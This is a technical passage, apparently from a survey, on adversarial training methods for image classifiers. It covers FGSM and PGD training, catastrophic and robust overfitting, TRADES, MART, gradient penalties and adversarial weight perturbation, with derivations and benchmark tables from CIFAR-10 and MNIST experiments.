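Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. It matches the earlier published results, but in their own comparison PGD training was 4.6 percentage points more accurate under attack. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, they also computed the exact share of images whose classification no perturbation within a budget of 0.1 could change. It was 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training, so the FGSM-trained network's robustness was real in that setting.

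Much of the speed-up came from making the ordinary parts of training faster. The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. With a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data, PGD training reached 45% accuracy under attack in 17.5 minutes. Fast training reached the same level in 6.3 minutes. A developer should therefore speed up the ordinary parts of training before weakening the attack.

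### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. Catastrophic overfitting is much more common in one-step training than in multi-step training. It differs from robust overfitting, a more gradual decline in robustness on test data that also affects PGD training.

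Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would think training was going well.

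To catch this failure, Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data and stop training if accuracy under this attack suddenly drops. For FGSM without a random start, this produced a model with 38.86% accuracy under PGD instead of zero, but only 71.14% on clean images. The check can miss the failure if its attack is too weak. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

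#### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM without a random start produces perturbations with too little variety. It moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, so the network learns to resist changes of that size but not smaller ones. They found some support for this when they attacked a collapsed model with PGD. The successful perturbations tended to lie further inside the allowed range than those for a robust model.

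Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, disagreed that variety is crucial. To test this, they modified ten-step PGD training, and accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the standard version. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a small colour image and a budget of 8/255, FGSM without a random start produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Starting from a random point, taking a step of 8/255 and clipping leaves about half the entries inside the range and lowers the typical norm to about 1.42. The one-step attack relies on the loss being close to linear, which holds better over shorter distances. The explanation also fits their finding that a random start no longer prevents the collapse when the budget is larger.

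The label leaking that Mądry and colleagues observed suggests another mechanism. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the one-step perturbation acting as a trigger that the network associates with a label. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify images perturbed by FGSM better than clean ones.

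Pan looks at the weights instead. Moving in a straight line from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to reverse the change. These accounts are partly compatible, since Pan describes how the weights can drift with little change in the training loss, and the others describe what the network learns when they do.

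#### Preventing the collapse

A random start often only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including larger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on abnormal adversarial examples. Developers can also use PGD briefly. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without a random start collapsed several times, but a few batches of PGD training restored the model's robustness each time.

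Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods with the same network, data and training schedule. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
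| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| FGSM, larger random start (N-FGSM) | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| FGSM, penalty on gradients that differ between nearby points (GradAlign) | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| FGSM, label information removed (LIET) | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against PGD on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% rather than close to zero. PGD with averaged weights is the right comparison for the fast methods, because the benchmark averages their weights too. LIET comes within half a percentage point of its score in well under half the time.

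An average can hide large differences between runs. Across the three runs, FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 percentage points, and ELLE, another one-step method, had one of 25.27. A method that does well on one dataset may also do poorly on another. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights scored 26.90%.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. Pan combines this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. The reset has to happen early because the running average eventually deteriorates too.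 In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one pass later and the run ended at 7.94%. Four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable. Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, and reports a collapse of the underlying method that the held-out images did not reveal. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights lose their robustness as well.

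### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim published a method in August 2026 that avoids the search. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units remain active, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. Johnson and Rim use the pattern of active units to work out the directions in which the network is most sensitive, without computing a gradient for the input.

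At each layer, one method subtracts the values before the ReLU units from the values after them and passes the difference through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out. This gives a vector $\phi_\ell$ in the network's output space. During training, the method adds a random multiple of $\phi_\ell$ to the outputs and penalises the network if its predicted probabilities change. This takes extra forward computation but no attack steps. An epoch, or one pass through the data, took 12.7 seconds, about as long as PGD training with 2.8 steps. PGD training with 40 steps took 8.7 times as long.

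Johnson and Rim found evidence that these directions matter. They attacked an ordinary network, then removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the corresponding input directions. This lowered the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

The trained network matched 40-step PGD training when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most 1.2% of the image's own norm, and three-step training up to 2%. These are very easy tests, however. At 2%, even an ordinary network classified 98.63% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 98.97% for the new method and 99.02% for 40-step training. The method falls behind at larger budgets, and the gap is widest for ℓ∞ attacks:

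| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training (%) | No input gradients (%) | Three-step PGD (%) | 40-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 98.91 | 99.12 | 99.15 | 99.17 |
| 0.050 | 90.32 | 95.46 | 97.34 | 97.44 |
| 0.100 | 25.00 | 70.05 | 86.47 | 88.67 |
| 0.150 | 0.00 | 12.57 | 38.42 | 47.76 |

At a budget of 0.150, the new method is 35.19 percentage points behind 40-step PGD training. Johnson and Rim trained all three robust models for ℓ2 perturbations, so the table shows how well that training carries over to another norm. None of the models would be useful at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The decline is expected from the method's design, since a large perturbation switches many units on or off and the directions computed at the clean image no longer describe the network. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on handwritten digits, where accuracy on clean images is already close to 100%,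 so its value for photographs is unknown.

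## Tying clean and perturbed predictions together in the loss

PGD training computes the loss only on perturbed images, so clean accuracy is largely a by-product. The developer can instead keep the ordinary loss on clean images and add a penalty that grows the more a perturbation within the allowed region changes the prediction. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019.

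### Deriving the TRADES loss

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the sign of a score $f(x)$ is the prediction. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus the clean accuracy, and the robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus the robust accuracy. An input can add to the robust error in only two ways: either the model already mislabels the clean input, or it labels that input correctly but the decision boundary lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs in the latter group the boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, so

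$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Lowering either the natural error or the robust error can raise the other. In one example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation changes its answer, so both errors are 50%.

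Neither error works directly as a training loss. Each one counts whole mistakes, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and the gradient is zero. For the natural error, the standard solution is to use a smooth, decreasing function $\phi$ of $f(x)y$, such as the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha) = \log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$. The boundary error takes one more step. If the boundary lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then some allowed point $x'$ has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign, so $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. As long as $\phi(0) \ge 1$, the value of $\phi$ at that point is at least 1, and dividing by a positive number $\lambda$ does not change this. It follows that

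$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

TRADES minimises the sum of the two smooth terms:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The second term compares two predictions with each other and does not use the label $y$, so the developer can also compute the penalty on unlabelled images.

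Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution and classifier. They also tested the bound on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s. The measured error was about 0.006, and the bound exceeded it by 0.006 to 0.007, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

With more than two classes, the usual version of the loss, as *SORA* presents it, is

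$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of label probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another. It is zero only if the two lists are identical. The proof covers the two-class case, and Zhang and colleagues describe the multi-class version as a heuristic.

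Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. The total loss is 0.33 when $1/\lambda = 1$. It rises to 1.46 when $1/\lambda = 6$, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the KL penalty.

### Why the search needs a small random start

The inner search looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. At the clean image, the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. A search that starts exactly there would therefore never move.

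Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel, about a quarter of one brightness level. This is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step however small the gradient is. Ordinary PGD training doesn't have this problem, since the loss for the correct label usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

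*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) searches for perturbations that maximise the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence, because the perturbation that changes the prediction most may not produce a wrong label.

### What a heavier penalty buys

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of $1/\lambda$ and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They used ten attack steps in training and tested the networks with 20-step PGD. In the table below, each change is relative to the row above, in percentage points:

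| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Change in clean | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | −1.75 | +11.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | −1.65 | +3.79 |
| 1.0 | 87.01 | 44.68 | −0.90 | +3.18 |
| 2.0 | 85.22 | 48.22 | −1.79 | +3.54 |
| 3.0 | 83.82 | 49.67 | −1.40 | +1.45 |
| 4.0 | 82.90 | 50.25 | −0.92 | +0.58 |
| 5.0 | 81.72 | 50.64 | −1.18 | +0.39 |

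Between 0.1 and 1.0, robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1.0 and 5.0 it rises by only about 1.1, and the last step loses three times as much clean accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times clean accuracy plus $q$ times robust accuracy. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 raises overall accuracy once $q$ exceeds about 14%, but moving from 4.0 to 5.0 raises it only when $q$ is above about 75%.

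The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, increasing $1/\lambda$ over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

With a larger network, TRADES at $1/\lambda = 1$ reached 88.64% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.14% under 20-step PGD. These figures are 1.3 and 2.1 points higher than those for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. More recent comparisons show a smaller advantage. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained both methods with the same network and schedule and also tested them with AutoAttack:

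| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 3$ | 84.94 | 50.23 | 47.51 |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 84.21 | 52.33 | 49.53 |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 9$ | 82.40 | 53.12 | 49.88 |

The returns still diminish under the stronger attack. At $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES beats PGD training by 1.2 points on clean images and 0.4 under AutoAttack, but PGD training does better under PGD. In *FrameShield* (2025), which is about detecting unusual events in video, TRADES was noticeably less robust than standard adversarial training on every dataset, though its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

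#### When a light penalty misleads

Robust accuracy measured at the low end of the sweep may overstate the networks' robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES networks resist PGD only because their gradients misdirect the attack, a defect known as gradient masking. They flagged a run when accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This happened in all ten CIFAR-100 runs and one of six CIFAR-10 runs at $1/\lambda = 1$, but in none at $1/\lambda = 6$. In another CIFAR-100 experiment at $1/\lambda = 1$, accuracy averaged 28.80% under PGD but 4.82% under AutoAttack.

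These CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 256 images. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches made masking more likely on CIFAR-100, and Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 in their sweep. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the perturbations that the KL search produces. To fix this, they check after each pass through the data whether the attack still converges properly, and if it does not, they add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next pass. In the CIFAR-100 runs at $1/\lambda = 3$ that had gone wrong, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in unaffected runs.

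### Extra weight on inputs the model gets wrong

The TRADES penalty rewards agreement between the clean and perturbed predictions even when both are wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much misclassified inputs matter. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack. Then they retrained the network, leaving those images unperturbed and perturbing the rest as before. Its robust accuracy on test images dropped sharply. Leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference.

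How they attacked the misclassified images hardly mattered, since one-step FGSM did about as well as ten-step PGD. The loss mattered much more. Adding a KL penalty on the misclassified images improved robustness considerably, and adding it on the correctly classified ones helped less. Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), therefore scales the penalty by how unsure the network is of the correct label:

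$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label on the clean image, and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in TRADES. PGD finds $x'$ by maximising the ordinary cross-entropy loss. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the loss on the attacked image plus a term that grows when any single wrong label becomes likely:

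$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big).$$

MART multiplies the KL penalty by 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the clean image, and by 0.9 when that probability is 10%. Because the weight varies continuously, it has a useful gradient, which a strict division into right and wrong predictions would not have.

On CIFAR-10, MART had 83.07% accuracy on clean images and 55.57% under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.90% and 50.25% for TRADES. With a larger network, MART's lead under PGD was 4.2 points at the end of training but 2.2 points when Wang and colleagues compared the best version of each network. Part of MART's advantage therefore comes from losing less robustness late in training.

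MART helps most when the task is hard enough that the network still misclassifies many training images. As the network becomes confident of the correct labels, $1-p_y(x)$ shrinks, and so does the penalty. Its advantage over TRADES under PGD was smaller on handwritten digits, at 1.9 points. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, MART was 1.9 points more robust than a TRADES-based method but 3.4 points less accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues tested with PGD and several other attacks, including one that does not use gradients, but not with AutoAttack.

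An input that the network only barely classifies correctly can also need more protection. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* changes the TRADES penalty to put more weight on less robust samples.

### Penalties on input gradients

A penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can replace the search altogether. If the loss is nearly linear within an ℓ∞ budget, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1.$$

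For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm. The developer adds the second term to the ordinary loss. Training then needs no attack steps, although each update has to differentiate the gradient itself. The penalty resembles the one Bishop derived for small random noise, but it applies to the slopes of the loss instead of the slopes of the network's output.

The approximation can fail badly when the network is confident. Suppose a logistic model has a score of 10 for the correct label and weights whose absolute values add up to 400. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is $400/(1+e^{10})$, or about 0.018, so with a budget of 8/255 the penalty is less than 0.001. An attack with the same budget lowers the score by 12.5, to about −2.5, so the model misclassifies the image and the loss rises to about 2.6. The penalty is tiny because the loss is almost flat at the clean image,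 but the attack moves the input past the flat part.

This may explain why Zhang and colleagues report 95.34% accuracy on clean images but 0% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on input gradients and without attacks during training. A gradient penalty alone is suitable only for budgets small enough that the loss stays close to linear.

A gradient penalty can be more useful as a supplement to an attack. GradAlign, the gradient penalty in Pan and Yao's benchmark, makes the loss closer to linear and FGSM more reliable, but it almost triples the training time. A stricter approach limits how quickly the network's output can change anywhere, and these Lipschitz limits can support a proof of robustness.

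### When clean and adversarial gradients disagree

Methods that combine a clean loss with an adversarial one sum two gradients with respect to the weights, and these can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a single feature, with a positive weight and a value of 0.1 on an image with label +1. On the clean image, increasing the weight lowers the loss. An attacker with a budget of 0.2, which is larger than the feature's value, can change the feature to −0.1, and increasing the weight then raises the loss.

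Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, analyse the problem for a small perturbation $\delta$. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $g_a$ that of the adversarial loss, then $g_a \approx g_c + H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. The difference between the gradients therefore grows with the size of the perturbation. They measure the conflict as $\|g_c\|_2\|g_a\|_2(1-\cos(g_c,g_a))$ and prove that, for an ℓ2 budget $\varepsilon$, it grows no faster than $\varepsilon^2$. This is only an upper bound, but they also observed the conflict when training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

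*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that about half of a ResNet-18's parameters received conflicting gradients when training included a simple penalty on differences between its internal activations for clean and attacked images. The proportion was about the same whatever the batch size. Two unrelated gradients would also disagree on about half the parameters, so this result is better evidence that the gradients were unrelated than that they were opposed.

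The usual approach is to take a fixed weighted average of the two gradients. Xue and colleagues instead adjust the mixture for each batch. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients and $\gamma$ a threshold that the developer chooses. If $c$ is above $\gamma$, the method uses the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it uses

$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|_2}{\|g_c\|_2}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-c\right)g_c.$$

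This adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between $g_*$ and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and gradients of equal length, it adds 1.33 times the clean gradient when the two are at right angles and 1.65 times when their cosine is −0.5. Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with exactly opposite gradients, which cancel in an equal average, but their formula also gives a zero gradient in that case.

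On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, the method had 86.59% accuracy on clean images, compared with 82.39% for an equal average of the two losses. Under PGD the figures were 74.42% and 47.03%, but that 27-point gain is hard to believe. When Xue and colleagues raised the attack budget to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.33%, which suggests that PGD was missing adversarial examples. An appendix to the paper's earlier version, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), confirms that the PGD figure is misleading, since it reports only 35.17% for the same network under AutoAttack. Under a targeted ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the new method scored 53.56% and the equal average 53.27%, and with a budget of 1 the equal average was ahead. The method clearly improves accuracy on clean images, but there is little evidence that it makes the network more robust.

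Ye and colleagues reached a different view of the clean gradient with ExGrad, a method that combines three gradients: one for clean images, one for attacked images, and one for attacked images with the weights also perturbed. For each batch, ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how far the correct label's score then exceeds the highest score among the wrong labels on attacked images. It uses these measurements to choose a multiplier for each gradient. The multipliers sum to one but may be negative. The clean gradient's multiplier soon became negative in most batches, so the method was subtracting that gradient. The overall update usually still moved in the clean gradient's direction because the other two gradients overlap with it.

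A limit on the size of the multipliers controls how much ExGrad can subtract. On CIFAR-100, ExGrad with a tight limit reached 57.80% clean accuracy and 27.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.96% and 25.78% for training that uses only the weight-perturbed gradient. On CIFAR-10, loosening the limit raised accuracy under PGD from 56.51% to 59.23%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96% and clean accuracy by four points.

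## Perturbing the weights during training

Adversarial training often makes a network much more robust on the training images than on new ones. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 passes through the data. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between clean accuracy on training and test images is always below ten percentage points. To reduce the gap in adversarial training, they perturbed the weights as well as the inputs.

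### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Part of this gap comes from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while it still rises on training data. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new data rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit does real harm in adversarial training. They compared the highest robust accuracy on test data during training with the accuracy at the end:

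| Dataset | Budget | Best (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but did not prevent it, and they lowered the peak. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much milder overfitting with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than with 8/255.

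The loss worsens even more than the accuracy. In Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, the average loss on attacked test images rose to around 4, compared with 2.3 for a classifier that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%. Most of the excess came from images the network got wrong, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

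The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them regularly during training and keeps the version of the network that does best on them. With 1,000 such images, Rice and colleagues obtained a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any point in training. They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, cutout and mixup, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images clearly improved on it, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

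Early stopping also changes the comparison between training methods. The TRADES model published by Zhang and colleagues had 56.6% robust accuracy, but when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack settings as the published result. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping at the right time.

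Robust overfitting has no agreed explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure of adversarial training, and names sharp loss surfaces and the memorisation of hard examples as likely factors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the training objective, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises. An attacker wants a wrong label, which is not quite the same as a high loss. Robust overfitting disappeared in experiments where the attack instead maximised the margin by which a wrong label outscored the correct one.

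### Attacking the weights as well as the inputs

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, early stopping left the network with only about 60% robust accuracy even on the training images. They wanted to train longer without losing robustness on new images, so they studied the shape of the loss surface to find a way.

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flatness could matter because the training and test data give slightly different loss surfaces. Suppose a network has one weight $\theta$, its training loss near the minimum is $c\theta^2$, and its test loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly, to $c(\theta-0.1)^2$. Training ends at $\theta = 0$, where the test loss is $0.01c$. The test loss is therefore 0.01 at a flat minimum with $c = 1$, but 1 at a sharp one with $c = 100$.

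Wu and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions and generating new attacks on the images at each setting. Earlier studies had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss, and had not found the expected link between flatness and a smaller gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. With new attacks, the loss surface was flat until robust accuracy peaked at the 103rd pass through the data, then became sharper as the gap widened. TRADES, MART and training with extra data led to flatter surfaces than plain PGD training.

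Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, trains for flatness directly. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD at the current weights, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images for the weights, and take one step that raises the loss. Limit the step in each layer to a small fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights.
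3. Compute a second gradient at these perturbed weights and use it for the usual update, which lowers the loss.
4. Subtract the perturbation from step 2.

If $v$ is the weight perturbation, $x'$ the attacked images and $\tau$ the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow (\theta + v) - \tau\,\nabla L(\theta+v,\,x',\,y) - v = \theta - \tau\,\nabla L(\theta+v,\,x',\,y).$$

The perturbation therefore affects training only by changing where the developer computes the gradient. For example, the logistic model that we updated by hand earlier had weights $(2, -1)$ and attacked input $(0.1, 0.4)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the perturbation moves the weights to about $(1.946, -1.217)$ and raises the loss from 0.798 to 0.850. This makes the update about 4% longer than it would be without the perturbation. The update's direction can't change in this model, because the gradient always lies along the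 attacked input, but in a deep network the direction changes too.

The two perturbations do different jobs. Each image gets its own input perturbation, whereas all the images in a batch share one weight perturbation. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

where $\theta_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and their perturbation.

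#### Why the limit is relative

A fixed limit on the weight perturbation makes little sense because the scale of the weights is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But relative to the weights, the largest perturbation a fixed limit allows would then be ten times smaller in the first layer and ten times larger in the second. A limit set relative to the weights allows the same relative perturbation in both versions of the network.

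The best value of $\gamma$ is small. Wu and colleagues found clear gains between 0.001 and 0.005, which moves each layer's weights by 0.1% to 0.5% of their overall size. At 0.02 the loss surface was flattest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

#### The PAC-Bayes argument

The theoretical case for the method rests on a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of result that limits the error on new data when someone adds random noise to the weights. Let $R(\theta)$ be the robust error on $n$ training examples and $u$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight. With probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of training data, the average robust error of the noisy network on new data is at most

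$$R(\theta) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_u[R(\theta+u)] - R(\theta)\Big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{p}\right)}.$$

The middle term measures sharpness, the average rise in error when noise moves the weights. If $\sigma$ is a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the size of the weight vector, the last term is constant, so the developer can lower the bound by reducing the training error and the sharpness. Wu and colleagues minimise the worst-case rise instead, because the average rise can't exceed it.

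The argument motivates the method but guarantees very little, so the case for the method is mainly experimental. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the last term falls below 100% only if $\alpha$ is greater than about 0.013. In a network with 11 million weights, noise of that strength would be about 42 times as long as the weight vector, and no network would work with that much noise added to its weights.

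### What weight perturbation gains

Wu and colleagues added weight perturbation to five training methods on CIFAR-10, using a large network, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and $\gamma = 0.005$. The results, in percent, are for the version of each network that did best under the given attack:

| Training method | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
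| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |
| PGD after pre-training on other images | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

With weight perturbation, TRADES gained 3.1 points under AutoAttack and 0.7 on clean images, so the method need not reduce clean accuracy. The robustness gain was smallest when training included extra unlabelled images, which already reduce overfitting, and clean accuracy then fell by 1.4 points. The table also shows that when neither method uses weight perturbation, MART beats TRADES by 2.2 points under 20-step PGD but trails it by 2.0 under AutoAttack, which qualifies the MART results in the previous section.

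Weight perturbation adds only one forward and backward pass to the eleven or so in a ten-step PGD update. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time on a smaller ResNet-18. Taking five or ten steps in the weights instead of one barely changed robust accuracy.

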